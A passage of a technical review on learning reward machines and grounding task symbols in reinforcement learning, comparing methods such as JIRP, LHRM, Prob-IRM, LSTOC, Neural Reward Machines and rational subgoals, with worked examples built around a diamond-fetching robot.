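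Parac and colleagues treat the search as a logic problem, using an encoding from a 2021 method called ISA. They use ILASP, a program that searches for a short set of logical rules that fits a list of examples. The rules state what blocks each arrow. The coffee arrow, for example, might be blocked by the absence of coffee, or by the presence of a decoration or the office. This makes the search space smaller than stating the formula directly would. Additional constraints fix how the stages are numbered, so that ILASP doesn't treat two copies of the same machine with different numbers as separate candidates.

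Most methods in this family alternate between acting and relearning. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues, 2022) describes this cycle for an algorithm called JIRP. The agent acts using a hypothesis machine, and the rewards the machine outputs are compared with those the agent receives. After a mismatch, JIRP adds the trace to its list of counterexamples and infers a new machine from the whole list. It also resets what the agent has learned about the value of its actions, so the agent has to learn those values again after every correction.

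### The smallest machine

Preferring fewer stages makes the learned machine much easier to read. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues compared several methods on MilkBucket, a crafting task which has three events in sequence. The two methods that minimise the number of stages, JIRP and their own, both produced a machine with four stages and three arrows. DeepSynth, which searches for a machine that predicts the next event well, produced 13.4 stages and 93.2 arrows on average. The agent can come across any event at any time in this environment, so there is little to predict, and DeepSynth fits chance patterns in the traces. It also took 326 seconds, compared with 3 seconds for their method and 17 for JIRP.

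But the smallest machine consistent with the traces can omit necessary steps. Parac and colleagues consider an office that the agent can reach only by way of the coffee machine. Every trace that contains "office" is a success, so a machine with a single arrow labelled "office" fits all the data and omits coffee. The same would happen with the diamond robot, even with perfect labels for the charger, board, wheel and diamond. No failed episode reaches the diamond, so if traces that run out of time count as incomplete, the smallest consistent machine has one arrow, labelled "diamond".

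LSTOC aims for the longer chain of subgoals because it looks for states that distinguish successes from failures at each step, even if a later event already implies them. A minimal automaton contains only what is needed to tell the outcomes apart. In the diamond example, the single arrow is enough to reward an agent, but it doesn't show a person how the robot reaches the diamond.

One remedy is to generate traces that the candidate machine would accept but the environment cannot produce, and add them as negative examples. For the diamond robot, one such trace would be "diamond" with no earlier event. Parac and colleagues note that a later version of DeepSynth does this for traces up to a chosen length, and that the right length depends on the task.

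### Machines that call other machines

Minimising the number of stages becomes difficult as tasks grow. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues therefore let an arrow in one machine call another machine. When the called machine reaches its accepting stage, control returns to the calling machine, which follows the arrow to its next stage. If any machine reaches its rejecting stage, the whole task fails. A machine may not call itself, directly or through others.

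To make a book in a crafting world, the agent has to make paper and leather, in either order, and then complete one more step. Paper and leather each take two events. If all the events are different, a flat machine needs nine stages because it represents "paper, then leather" and "leather, then paper" separately. The hierarchy needs eleven: five for the book, three for paper and three for leather. However, the search never has to find more than five stages at once, and "make paper" needs to be learned only once for all the tasks that use it.

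Reuse can make the difference much larger. If the lowest machine has three arrows and each machine above it calls the one below three times, a six-level hierarchy has 18 arrows and the equivalent flat machine has 3⁶ = 729. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues prove that every hierarchy has an equivalent flat machine, and that its size can grow exponentially with the number of levels.

If the first event for paper and the first event for leather occur together, both calls could start. To keep the hierarchy deterministic, one call in the calling machine has a condition that blocks it when the first event for the other is present.

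The learning algorithm LHRM works from simple tasks to complex ones. Its 13 crafting tasks were split into four levels, with paper on the first, for example, books on the second and cake on the fourth. The agent starts a new level only when it performs well on every task in the levels below. To learn the first machine for a task, LHRM collects a set of goal traces and uses the shortest. When it started from only one goal trace, it ran out of time in every version of the crafting world.

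The skills from lower levels also help the agent find those traces. In a four-room grid with lava, an agent limited to elementary moves needed 128 times as many episodes to collect goal traces for MilkBucket as one that could use its existing skills. The advantage was smaller in open grids without lava, where a random walk comes across most objects.

Learning a hierarchical machine for MilkBucket took 1.5 seconds, compared with 3.2 seconds for a flat one. For the book, the hierarchical version took at most a few minutes, while learning an informative flat machine was not feasible. On two tasks in WaterWorld, a box of moving coloured balls that the agent has to touch in a certain order, LHRM needed a few seconds, while the flat learners reached the two-hour limit.

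The hierarchy reflects the list of tasks as much as the agent's experience. LHRM can describe a book as paper and leather only because the user made paper and leather separate tasks and stated the level of each. It could not have discovered "make paper" as a unit from the book task alone. A longer list can also slow learning. When LHRM could call only the machines a task needed, it learned five to seven times faster in the crafting world, because each extra machine is another possible label for every arrow.

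### When the labels contain errors

All of these constraints assume that the labels are correct. Verginis and colleagues show what can happen when labels are wrong, using a grid of ten squares where an agent must bring coffee to an office and avoid obstacles. The agent's sensors wrongly report an obstacle on the coffee square and a second office next to the real one. The agent collects the coffee and crosses the false office to the real one, where it receives its reward. The correct machine would reject this successful run because of the false obstacle.

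No other deterministic machine works either, because it would have to give different outputs for the same input. The agent's record ends in "office, office", with a reward on the second "office". If the agent had waited on the false office for a step, the record would also end in "office, office", but without a reward.

Verginis and colleagues solve this by improving the labels. The agent keeps a probability for each symbol in each state, updates it with every sensor reading, and treats the symbol as present if the probability is at least 0.5. When the probabilities have changed enough, the algorithm discards the machine and its counterexamples and starts again. They prove that it eventually finds a machine equivalent to the true one, provided that the estimates become more likely right than wrong and that episodes are long enough. But the updates depend on the agent returning to the same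 states, so the method is hard to use when states are continuous.

Parac and colleagues accept that the labels will stay noisy. Their method, Prob-IRM, published in late 2026, allows the machine to disagree with some traces, at a price:

1. Turn each sensor reading into a probability that the event really happened.
2. Draw ten ordinary traces from each noisy trace, including each event with its probability. If the sensors give coffee a probability of 0.9, about nine of the ten traces will contain it.
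3. Give each distinct trace a penalty that grows with the number of times it was drawn. Scale the penalties so that rare kinds of outcome still count.
4. Find the machine with the lowest sum of its own length and the penalties of the traces it gets wrong.
5. While the agent acts, keep a probability for each stage of the machine, since the agent cannot be sure which events have occurred.
6. Learn a new machine when the current one assigns too little probability to the outcomes that occur, and adopt it only if its score is better.

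The scaling in Step 3 corrects an imbalance in early training, when a randomly moving agent steps on decorations much more often than it delivers coffee. Without the scaling, the first machine learned only to avoid decorations.

Prob-IRM also generates traces from its current machine and adds them to the examples at a quarter of the normal weight. A trained agent tends to repeat one good route, so traces of other routes become rare and would start to look like noise. The generated traces keep those other routes in the examples. They made learning substantially faster on the longest WaterWorld task.

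### How well Prob-IRM copes with noise

Parac and colleagues tested Prob-IRM on three office tasks and three WaterWorld tasks, with sensor confidence at 100, 90 and 80 per cent. Confidence is the probability that an event has happened when the sensor reports it. The individual readings are much more accurate than these figures suggest. In the paper's example, two of 108 squares have coffee, and a sensor that is right 99 per cent of the time gives a confidence of only 65 per cent. With the same map, 80 per cent confidence requires a sensor that is right about 99.5 per cent of the time. Such a sensor still falsely reports coffee about once every 200 steps, in episodes of up to 500 steps.

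In the main experiments, only the sensor for the first required event was noisy, except in the task of collecting coffee and mail in either order, where both sensors were. Prob-IRM solved all six tasks at 90 and 100 per cent confidence and performed nearly as well as an agent with a perfect hand-written machine, though it usually took longer to reach that level. At 80 per cent it did worse on the hardest office task, visiting four locations in order, because of one difficult set of maps. ISA did well on most tasks without noise but much worse with it. An agent with a recurrent network instead of a machine failed on all three office tasks, even with perfect sensors.

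The comparison is not entirely fair to ISA, the older method. ISA failed on the longest WaterWorld task even without noise, although it had solved that task in earlier work. Parac and colleagues attribute this to their training setup, which collects many episodes before checking for counterexamples and then gives ISA all of them at once.

Longer tasks were the main weakness. With 80 per cent confidence, agents learned to visit up to three locations in order, but performance began to fall at four and dropped sharply at five. Parac and colleagues explain that error-free traces become exponentially rarer as tasks grow. If each required event has an 80 per cent chance of appearing in a drawn trace, all of them appear in 41 per cent of traces for four locations and 33 per cent for five. That decline seems too small to explain the sharp drop alone, so false reports and the difficulty of the search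 probably contribute too. On the four-location task at this noise level, ILASP took 27 per cent of the total running time on average and 75 per cent in the worst case. On the coffee delivery task, it took less than 0.01 per cent.

These tests measure the agent's reward, which is weak evidence that the machine describes the task correctly. When all the relevant sensors in the coffee task were noisy, Prob-IRM outperformed the perfect hand-written machine. False sensor readings could move the hand-written machine to its accepting stage too early, while the learned machine moved towards acceptance more slowly. The learned machine was therefore better for controlling the agent, although it described the task "fetch coffee, then go to the office" less faithfully.

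Penalties also remove the guarantee of convergence. ISA must satisfy every example and provably converges after a finite number of steps, whereas Prob-IRM can alternate between two machines forever. Suppose the agent may visit either A or B, each arrow adds 6 to a machine's total, the penalties add up to 10, and Prob-IRM picks the machine with the lowest total. After one visit to A and two to B, the penalties for leaving out A and B are about 3 and 7. A machine with both arrows totals 12, one with only A about 13, and one with only B about 9, so Prob-IRM drops A. More visits to A then reverse the choice. Each switch needs more new traces than the one before, and the hundredth needs about 500 million, so Parac and colleagues consider endless alternation unlikely in practice.

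### Testing which subgoals make others possible

A trace shows that one event came before another, but the order could just be the agent's habit. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Targeted Causal Interventions* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2025) presents HRC, a method in which the agent experiments to find out whether one event depends on the other. HRC starts with a list of resources, such as wood, stone and a pickaxe, and treats obtaining each as a subgoal. It then learns a graph in which an arrow from one subgoal to another means that the first helps make the second possible. An AND subgoal requires all its parents in the graph, and an OR subgoal requires at least one.

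In the HRC example, a craftsman first learns to collect wood and stone, which need nothing else. HRC then picks one of these skills, say collecting stone, and has the agent use it and then act at random. No pickaxe appears, because a pickaxe also needs wood. When HRC has the agent collect wood as well, some episodes produce a pickaxe, and HRC adds arrows from wood and stone to the pickaxe in its graph. The agent can then practise making a pickaxe, and HRC can use this new skill in further experiments.

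HRC identifies a subgoal's parents by using the subgoals achieved so far to predict whether the agent will have achieved that subgoal at the next step. The prediction is a weighted sum, fitted with a penalty on the number of nonzero weights, and subgoals with positive weights count as parents. Khorasani and colleagues prove that the best solution identifies the right parents in a simplified model, where noise flips each AND or OR result with a probability below one half. Their experiments penalize the size of the weights instead, so the theorem does not directly cover this case.

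Some arrows cannot be found even in principle. Suppose a pickaxe needs both wood and a workbench, and a workbench also needs wood. The agent can never have a workbench without first obtaining wood, so no experiment can show whether the pickaxe needs wood directly. The order is still correct, because wood comes before the workbench and the workbench comes before the pickaxe.

HRC reduces the training needed by choosing which subgoals to experiment on. One rule picks the subgoal with the largest estimated effect on the final goal, and another picks the one that appears to lie on the shortest path to it. For a tree of n subgoals with branching factor b, the training needed grows at most in proportion to b·log²n with targeted choice, and at least in proportion to b·n² with random choice. The advantage is smaller in denser graphs. For random graphs with a density parameter c between 0 and 1, the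 targeted bound is n^(4/3 + 2c/3)·log n, which approaches the n² of random choice as c approaches 1. The targeted rules also beat random choice in simulations on synthetic graphs, especially sparse ones. Khorasani and colleagues also report that HRC needed less training than earlier hierarchical methods in a two-dimensional version of Minecraft.

The diamond task mixes AND and OR, because getting the diamond requires power and either a board or a wheel. To represent this in such a graph, the user would have to include "able to cross the river" in the list as an OR subgoal, with the board and the wheel as its parents. The diamond would then be an AND subgoal that needs this ability and a charged battery. The robot also has to charge before it fetches anything, but only because the other order takes too long. It can pick up a board without charging, so the graph has no arrow from the charger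 to the board and would permit either order.

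## Attaching human-readable symbols

LSTOC's finished tree for the diamond task has four distinct key states, all identified only by coordinates, so a reader can't tell from the tree that (0,9) is a charger. Such names can come from a task specification, demonstrations with short instructions, states that people have labelled, or a language model that describes what it is shown.

### Matching key states to a specification

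Xu and Fekri take the names from the task specification. The user writes c;(b∨w);d without knowing where anything is. LSTOC then tries to assign the symbols to its key states so that every path in the tree completes the task. It does this by solving an integer linear program, a set of linear equations and inequalities whose variables must be whole numbers (here 0 or 1).

The variable v(k,l) is 1 if key state k has name l. The variable x(m,n,i,j) is 1 if the n-th key state on path m moves the task machine from stage i to stage j. The diamond task has four key states, four symbols, four stages and two paths of three key states each, so it needs 16 variables of the first kind and 96 of the second. The program has these constraints:

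- Each key state has at most one name: Σₗ v(k,l) ≤ 1.
- Each symbol names exactly one key state: Σₖ v(k,l) = 1.
- Each key state on a path causes exactly one move, which may leave the machine in the same stage.
- Each path begins in the first stage, and each move starts where the previous one ended.
- A move is allowed only if the key state's name triggers it in the machine.
- The last move on each path ends in an accepting stage.

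Names belong to key states, not to nodes of the tree, so (9,9) must have the same name at the end of both paths. The table shows the path through the board under two assignments of names, the second of which swaps the names of the charger and the board.

| Key state | Name in first assignment | Machine | Name in second assignment | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,9) | charger | u₀ to u₁ | board | stays in u₀ |
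| (3,7) | board | u₁ to u₂ | charger | u₀ to u₁ |
| (9,9) | diamond | u₂ to u₃ | diamond | stays in u₁ |

The first assignment ends in the accepting stage u₃. With (7,1) named "wheel", the other path also ends there, so the program accepts it. The second assignment ends in u₁, and the program rejects it.

Two of the formulas in the paper cannot be right as printed. The transition constraint reads x(m,n,i,j) ≤ δ(i,l,j)·v(k,l) for every k and l, where δ(i,l,j) is 1 if symbol l moves the machine from i to j. No key state can have all the names at once, so some v(k,l) is always 0. The constraint then forces every x to 0, although each key state must cause one move. A working version adds up the symbols and lets an unnamed key state leave the machine where it is:

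x(m,n,i,j) ≤ Σₗ δ(i,l,j)·v(k,l) + [i=j]·(1 − Σₗ v(k,l))

In this version, k is the key state at position n of path m, and [i=j] is 1 if the move stays in the same stage and 0 otherwise. The printed constraint on the last move also uses the wrong index. It requires the machine to be in an accepting stage before the move instead of after it, so the robot would have to complete the task before reaching the diamond. Xu and Fekri solved the program with Gurobi, a commercial solver, so their code presumably differs from the printed formulas.

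The objective is the total number of names in use, Σ v(k,l), and is meant to leave out key states that are only bottlenecks. It has no effect, because each symbol must already name exactly one key state, so the total is 4 for every permitted assignment in the diamond task. The solver can return any of these assignments, including one with the board and the wheel swapped.

The second constraint also limits the tasks whose subgoals LSTOC can name. If the map had two chargers, the tree would contain a branch for each, but only one could be called "charger". Paths through the other would never reach the accepting stage, so the program would have no solution. It would have one only if the two chargers looked so alike that LSTOC's encoder merged them.

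### Reusing the names in new surroundings

Once LSTOC has a labelling function, the agent can use it on other tasks with the same symbols. Xu and Fekri tested this in Office and Crafter. They learned the names on one task, then gave the agent a different task and its task machine. The agent received an extra reward whenever it visited a named key state that moved the machine closer to acceptance. They also rearranged the wall segments in Office and added objects the agent had not seen before (drink, sand, table and zombie) to Crafter.

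In both environments, the agent with the extra rewards learned the new task much faster than an agent with the same recurrent network that received a reward only on completion. Xu and Fekri conclude that the labelling function adapts to a new layout and ignores unfamiliar objects. But the results appear only as learning curves, and the comparison favours the first agent, because only it had the task machine and a reward for each step of progress. A third agent with a hand-written labelling function would have shown how much errors in the learned function slowed learning. A function with one wrong name out of four could still speed up learning, since the other three rewards would guide the agent towards completing the task.

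### Learning names by gradient descent

LSTOC first finds the key states and then names them. *Neural Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2024) combines the two steps by training a neural network, the grounder, to give every observation a probability for each symbol, including one for "nothing here". The task machine is known, but the agent doesn't know which observations the machine's symbols refer to.

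Because the symbols are uncertain, the stage of the machine is uncertain too. The method keeps a row of probabilities q, one for each stage, and updates it after each observation s:

qₜ = Σₚ g(p|sₜ) · qₜ₋₁Mₚ

Here g(p|s) is the grounder's probability for symbol p, and Mₚ is the matrix of the machine's moves for that symbol. The predicted reward is qₜ multiplied by a second matrix, which lists the reward for each stage.

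Suppose the diamond robot starts in u₀ and the grounder rates its first observation as 0.6 charger and 0.4 nothing. The machine is then in u₁ with probability 0.6. The grounder rates the next observation as 0.3 board, 0.2 wheel, 0.3 charger and 0.2 nothing. Either the board or the wheel moves the machine from u₁ to u₂, so the probability of u₂ is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. If the robot receives the reward for u₂, the loss is −ln 0.30, or about 1.2. Training lowers this loss by raising the probability of "charger" for the first observation and of "board" and "wheel" for the second, though nothing in this episode favours "board" over "wheel" or the reverse.

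The agent chooses its actions based on the observation and the estimated stage, and every 120 episodes the grounder trains on the recorded observations and rewards. The estimated stages are mostly wrong at first but become more accurate as the grounder trains.

This method needs more informative rewards than LSTOC does. In one of the paper's examples, the agent must visit a pickaxe, a door and a lava square in any order, which requires a machine with eight stages. If only the last stage gave a reward, the grounder would learn nothing from unsuccessful episodes, and from a successful one it would learn only that the final observation was one of the three items. Umili and colleagues therefore make the reward depend on the distance to the final stage, which divides the eight stages into four levels. To give this reward, the environment must detect items such as the pickaxe. That is easy in a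 simulator, but a person training a physical robot would have to build the detector that the method is meant to replace.

Umili and colleagues tested eight tasks in a small grid world with five symbols. The agent observed its coordinates in one version and an image of the grid in the other. Over five runs per task, its rewards came close to those of an agent given the true labelling function, especially with coordinates. An agent with a recurrent network and no task machine usually did much worse. These results show that the grounder helps the agent, but rewards are only indirect evidence that the names are right. The items also stayed in the same places, and Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* that a fixed layout reduces naming to recognising one image for each symbol.

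According to Pannacci and colleagues, a 2025 extension can learn the machine as well as the grounder. This removes the need for a specification, but the specification also connects the symbols to words. If the method learns both the machine and the grounder from rewards, the symbols are arbitrary numbers again, as in the work of Shehab and colleagues.

### One grounder for many tasks

In their own method, Pannacci and colleagues drop the detailed rewards and instead train the grounder on many tasks. Each episode uses a task formula from a fixed set of 10,000. The agent receives 1 if it completes the task, −1 if it makes completion impossible by breaking a rule, and 0 otherwise. Each formula has its own machine, but all the machines share one grounder.

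The variety of tasks makes up for the sparse reward. If the task is "egg, then pickaxe", success means that the last observation shows a pickaxe. Success on another task that ends with the egg identifies the egg. Tasks that forbid an item also help, because the penalty arrives as soon as the agent touches it, and the grounder learned faster on these tasks. It trains only on episodes with a reward or a penalty, and on episodes in which its own symbols wrongly indicated that the task was over.

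As the agent acts, the method takes the grounder's most likely symbol and removes the completed part from the formula. Once the grounder detects the egg, "egg, then pickaxe, then door" becomes "pickaxe, then door", and the policy receives this shorter formula. At any step, a person can also read the formula to see what the agent is treating as unfinished. If the grounder mistakes the egg for something else, the policy will receive the wrong formula.

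The method clearly outperformed Kuo and colleagues' 2020 approach, which builds a separate network for each formula by combining modules for its symbols and operators. The table gives the average return for learned names, true names and the 2020 approach, in that order. In the Minecraft-like grid, the items change position every episode. FlatWorld is a continuous plane with coloured zones.

| Environment and type of task | Tasks like those in training | Longer sequences | More sequences at once |
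|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, several sequences in parallel | 1.00 / 1.00 / 0.95 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 0.43 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 0.84 |
| Grid, with an item to avoid | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.03 | 0.77 / 0.75 / −0.02 | 0.96 / 0.96 / −0.01 |
| FlatWorld, several sequences in parallel | 1.00 / 1.00 / 0.90 | 0.99 / 1.00 / 0.81 | 0.93 / 0.98 / 0.14 |
| FlatWorld, with a zone to avoid | −0.01 / 0.00 / −0.01 | −0.21 / −0.18 / −0.25 | −0.19 / −0.15 / −0.30 |

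Pannacci and colleagues also compared the grounder's symbols with the true ones. In the grid, accuracy levelled off within a million frames, 5 per cent of the training run. In FlatWorld, accuracy exceeded 95 per cent but stayed below 100, because it is hard to tell from an image whether the agent is just inside or just outside a zone.

The last row of the table covers the FlatWorld tasks with a zone to avoid. No agent learned to complete these tasks, even with the true names, although the grounder was more than 95 per cent accurate. An agent can therefore fail at a task even when almost all its symbols are correct.

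All of this assumes that exactly one symbol is true at a time and that each symbol refers to the agent's location. A symbol such as "the battery is charged" would violate these assumptions, because it stays true after the robot leaves the charger.

### Long formulas without an automaton

Pannacci and colleagues computed the machines for their 10,000 formulas in advance because computing them during training would have taken too long. In the worst case, an automaton's size grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Andreoni, Buliga and colleagues (2026), in *Time to Reason*, avoid the automaton by evaluating the formula directly with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can have any truth value between 0 and 1.

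In the version that worked best, known as Product semantics, "a and b" has the value ab, "a or b" has the value a + b − ab, and "eventually a" combines the values of a at the current step and all later ones with "or". For example, the formula "eventually charger, and from then on eventually diamond" can be evaluated on a record of two observations, for which a network gives "charger" the values 0.8 and 0.1, and "diamond" the values 0.1 and 0.9. "Eventually diamond" has the value 1 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.91 at the first step and 0.9 at the second. Combining it with "charger" gives 0.8 × 0.91 ≈ 0.73 at the first step and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 at the second. The whole formula has the value 1 − 0.27 × 0.91 ≈ 0.75. If the record is labelled "yes", training adjusts all four network values to move this result towards 1.

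Two other versions of fuzzy logic give the network less to learn from. Gödel semantics uses the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or". The formula in the example then has the value 0.8, which comes only from the first value of "charger", so training adjusts only that value. In Łukasiewicz semantics, "a and b" has the value a + b − 1, or 0 if that is negative. The network then learns nothing from a rule that must hold at each of ten steps unless the average truth value exceeds 0.9, which is rare before training.

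Andreoni and colleagues tested the three versions on sequences of 2 to 10 time steps, with three images of handwritten digits or clothing at each step. The network received one yes-or-no label per sequence for whether the sequence obeyed the formula. The table shows the percentage of images the network named correctly, followed by the percentage of sequences it classified correctly, both averaged over four settings and ten runs.

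| Symbols in the formula | Product | Gödel | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9 / 99.9 | 99.9 / 99.9 | 94.9 / 96.6 |
| 4 | 97.7 / 98.9 | 62.2 / 90.0 | 64.0 / 90.6 |
| 6 | 93.3 / 97.0 | 32.1 / 88.6 | 49.2 / 89.3 |
| 8 | 89.2 / 96.0 | 19.9 / 86.2 | 37.6 / 87.7 |

With eight symbols, the Gödel version classified 86 per cent of sequences correctly but named only 20 per cent of the images correctly, not far above the 12.5 per cent expected from guessing. A high score on task outcomes is therefore weak evidence that the names are correct. Most of the evidence for Neural Reward Machines and LSTOC has this limitation, because it comes from how well an agent performs with the learned symbols.

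Andreoni and colleagues also compared the Product version with FuzzyA and NeSyA, two methods that use automata. FuzzyA is based on the same idea as Neural Reward Machines. All three were about equally accurate on most formulas, but the Product version was much faster. With eight symbols, its logic took at most 0.07 seconds per training epoch, compared with 2 to 5 seconds for FuzzyA and 5 to 10 seconds for NeSyA. On sequences of 200 steps with eight symbols, it took 1.6 seconds, compared with 24 for FuzzyA and 33 for NeSyA. On these sequences it also named 95.6 per cent of images correctly, compared with 92.2 per cent for FuzzyA and 95.0 per cent for NeSyA. The times exclude building the automata, so the real difference in speed is larger.

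Andreoni and colleagues generated the sequences in these experiments at random rather than collecting them from an agent. In the test with long sequences, they also chose the formulas so that the labels would be fairly balanced. An agent's trajectories are much less varied, and nearly all the labels from an untrained robot would be "no".

### Demonstrations with short instructions

Luo and colleagues learn names from the demonstrator's choice of actions, whereas the methods above learn them from outcomes. Each demonstration comes with an instruction such as "mine wood, then craft boat", but without labels for where one step ends and the next begins. For every term in the instructions, the method trains a classifier that returns true in states where that subgoal is complete. Luo and colleagues call these classifiers rational subgoals because the training assumes that the demonstrator acts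 sensibly.

To measure how sensible an action is, a planner estimates J(a), the cost of finishing the task if the next action is a. The rationality of a is then

exp(−αJ(a)) / Σ exp(−αJ(a′)),

where the sum runs over all available actions and a larger α assumes a more careful demonstrator. In their experiments α is 1 and each move costs 0.1. Suppose a robot walks five squares in a straight line and stops. If "charger" means the square where it stopped, every move was the best one available. If "charger" means a square in the opposite direction, every move made the remaining route two moves longer and so 0.2 more expensive. Each move is then e^0.2, or 1.22, times as likely under the first meaning as under the second. After five moves, the first meaning is 2.7 times as likely. One short walk settles little, but hundreds of demonstrations add up.

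Given the current classifiers, the method searches for the way of dividing each demonstration into steps that makes its actions look most rational. It then adjusts the classifiers to improve the score. When one step ends and the next begins, the state must satisfy the first step's subgoal but not yet the second's. An additional term favors classifiers that make a demonstration fit its own instruction better than randomly drawn ones.

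Luo and colleagues tested this in Crafting World, a grid with 47 types of object. They trained on 26 single-step tasks and 26 compound tasks, with 400 expert demonstrations for each. The single-step tasks help a great deal, because if the whole instruction is "mine wood", the agent must have mined wood by the final state. A planner that used the learned subgoals completed 99.6 per cent of compound tasks of the kinds in the training data and 97.8 per cent of tasks that combined the same terms in new ways. The best of three imitation and reward-learning baselines completed 36.5 and 1.8 per cent. The paper reports a second pair of results, 82.0 and 78.2 per cent, once for a continuous environment called Playroom and again for a version of Crafting World with images, so one of these must be a mistake.

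A subgoal can be useful for planning and still have a misleading name. In their supplement, Luo and colleagues report that training often got stuck when one network judged both whether a subgoal was complete and whether it was incomplete. With a separate network for each, average planning success rose from 75 to 99.6 per cent. They suggest that separate networks allow more working solutions. For "mine wood", these include "there is wood in the inventory" and "there is a tree on the map, and both an axe and wood are in the inventory". Both lead the planner to the same behaviour, but a reader would expect "mine wood" to mean only the first. If the agent received wood on a map without trees, the second classifier would return false.

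The names also let the method plan from a single goal. It counts how often one named subgoal comes before another in the demonstrations, and uses these counts to propose a sequence of steps. On goals that needed four or five steps, a search guided this way reached a 70 per cent success rate after examining 4,311 nodes, while a search without subgoals needed 19,220. The proposed plan is a readable list such as "grab axe, then mine wood, then craft plank, then craft boat". However, the counts cannot show whether one step must come before another or whether the demonstrators were just in the habit of doing them in that order.

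One could apply this method to a trained agent by treating its trajectories as demonstrations and writing an instruction for each. That would work only if the agent acted efficiently. If it always took a pointless detour, training would favour giving the nearest term in the instruction a meaning that made the detour look sensible.

### Labelling the states directly

The simplest way to learn a labelling function is to train a classifier on labelled examples. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) starts with a fixed set of trajectories in which every state has a label for every symbol, such as "red", "green", "blue", "triangle" and "circle". Any standard classifier can learn from these labels. Several symbols can be true in the same state, whereas the method of Pannacci and colleagues allows only one.

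The user can then write any reward machine with these symbols. In one example, the agent must reach a red triangle, then a green object, then a blue object that is not a triangle. The classifier supplies the machine's symbols, and the machine's output is the agent's only reward. Random exploration may never reach a red triangle, so the method also uses the labelled trajectories to learn how promising a state is for each part of a task. This guides the agent before it first succeeds.

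Li and colleagues tested this method in a grid world with images and in simulated robot manipulation. It outperformed methods that learn to connect whole instructions with behaviour, and the agents learned behaviours absent from the labelled data. These results support their view that learning the basic terms and combining them by rule takes less data than learning complete instructions.

Direct labels make the meaning of each word much clearer than task outcomes can. If someone has labelled the board and the wheel separately, nothing in the labels would lead the classifier to swap them. But an agent that uses the classifier to reward itself has no external signal to reveal the classifier's errors. If the classifier mistakes a patch of shadow for a charger, the robot will count standing in the shadow as charging, and training may teach it to go there.

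### Names from a language model

A language model can supply names without a specification, an instruction or a labelled state, as one did for the clusters in Pan and colleagues' robot-arm experiments. This takes little human effort and works for segments and clusters that no one anticipated.

In LSTOC, a wrong name can make a path fail the specification. Pan and colleagues' method lacks this connection between name and task. Their robot behaves the same whatever its clusters are called, so its success rate doesn't measure whether the names are accurate. The names could be tested directly wherever reference labels exist, as in the Minecraft episodes of Harvey and colleagues. One could have the model describe each segment, then count how often a person reading only the description picked the correct label from the list.

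Language models can also propose the list of subgoals, as in *STO-RL*. The matching methods in this section could use such a list as a specification, but they would treat it as correct. If the list left out the charger, LSTOC would keep restarting because its tree was too deep.

### What people have to supply

The methods move the human work to different places, and they also differ in how directly anyone has tested the names.

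| Method | Input from people | Evidence about the names |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and Fekri | A task machine, and success or failure for each episode | Faster learning on new tasks |
| Umili and colleagues | A task machine, and rewards that reflect progress | Rewards close to those with true names |
| Pannacci and colleagues | 10,000 task formulas, and a reward or penalty when an episode is decided | Accuracy above 95% |
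| Andreoni and colleagues | A formula, and a yes-or-no label for each sequence | Accuracy of 89% with eight symbols |
| Luo and colleagues | 400 demonstrations per task with instructions, and a model of the environment | Success of plans that use them |
| Li and colleagues | A label for every symbol in every state of a set of trajectories | Success on new tasks |
| Pan and colleagues | Sample images for a language model | None from the robot's success, which does not depend on the names |

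The amount of work depends on who can provide the input. For the diamond robot, the specification takes a minute to write, but LSTOC may need tens of thousands of episodes, each judged as a success or failure. A program can judge them in a simulator, but a person might have to watch them in a real building. Labelling a 100-step episode for four symbols takes 400 yes-or-no answers, though most are "no" and the labels can be reused for every later task with the same symbols. Demonstrations take little extra work when people already perform the task, but a lot when an expert has to perform it 400 times.

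## When the data cannot settle the names

A set of names can agree with the task specification and every recorded episode and still be wrong. The diamond task has four key states and four symbols, so there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to pair them. Both paths in the subgoal tree must complete c;(b∨w);d, and each path has only three key states, so each state must match one step of the task. The first, (0,9), must be the charger, and the last, (9,9), must be the diamond. But (3,7) could be the board and (7,1) the wheel, or the reverse. That leaves two of the 24 assignments, and neither the specification nor the episodes can show which one is correct.

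More episodes would not help, because swapping "board" and "wheel" in any sequence of events leaves the task machine's stages unchanged. Both assignments therefore predict the same result for every episode, including the failures.

Xu and Fekri describe the same problem for (a;b;c)∨(d;e;f), a task with two separate routes. Of the 720 ways to assign six symbols to six key states, only two make both routes succeed. One is correct, and the other swaps the routes, so all six names are wrong. The number of remaining assignments grows quickly with the number of choices, and a task with ten either-or choices in a row leaves 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

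A swapped name does no harm while the robot repeats the same task, but it causes errors when someone uses the name for another purpose. A robot told to fetch the board would go to the wheel, and a person who read the tree to learn which route the robot took would get the wrong answer.

### Reasoning shortcuts

Researchers who combine neural networks with logical rules call such a mistake a reasoning shortcut. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) illustrate it in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* with a car that must stop for pedestrians and red lights. A network trained only on whether the car should stop can mistake pedestrians for red lights without making a wrong decision. Suppose a new rule then lets the car proceed in an emergency if no pedestrians are on the street. In an emergency, the car would drive on even with a person in the street, because the network would identify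 that person as a red light.

Umili and colleagues define a reasoning shortcut for temporal tasks as a map α from the set of symbols to itself that changes at least one symbol and still agrees with the specification on all the data. In the diamond task, one such map swaps "board" and "wheel" and leaves the other symbols unchanged.

LSTOC's integer program uses each symbol exactly once, which excludes many shortcuts. The neural grounder in Neural Reward Machines has no such restriction, so it could also label both objects "board" or both "wheel", giving four possible readings instead of two. In general, M interchangeable symbols leave M! readings if each symbol must have its own object, and Mᴹ if objects can share a symbol. For four symbols, that is 24 readings versus 256.

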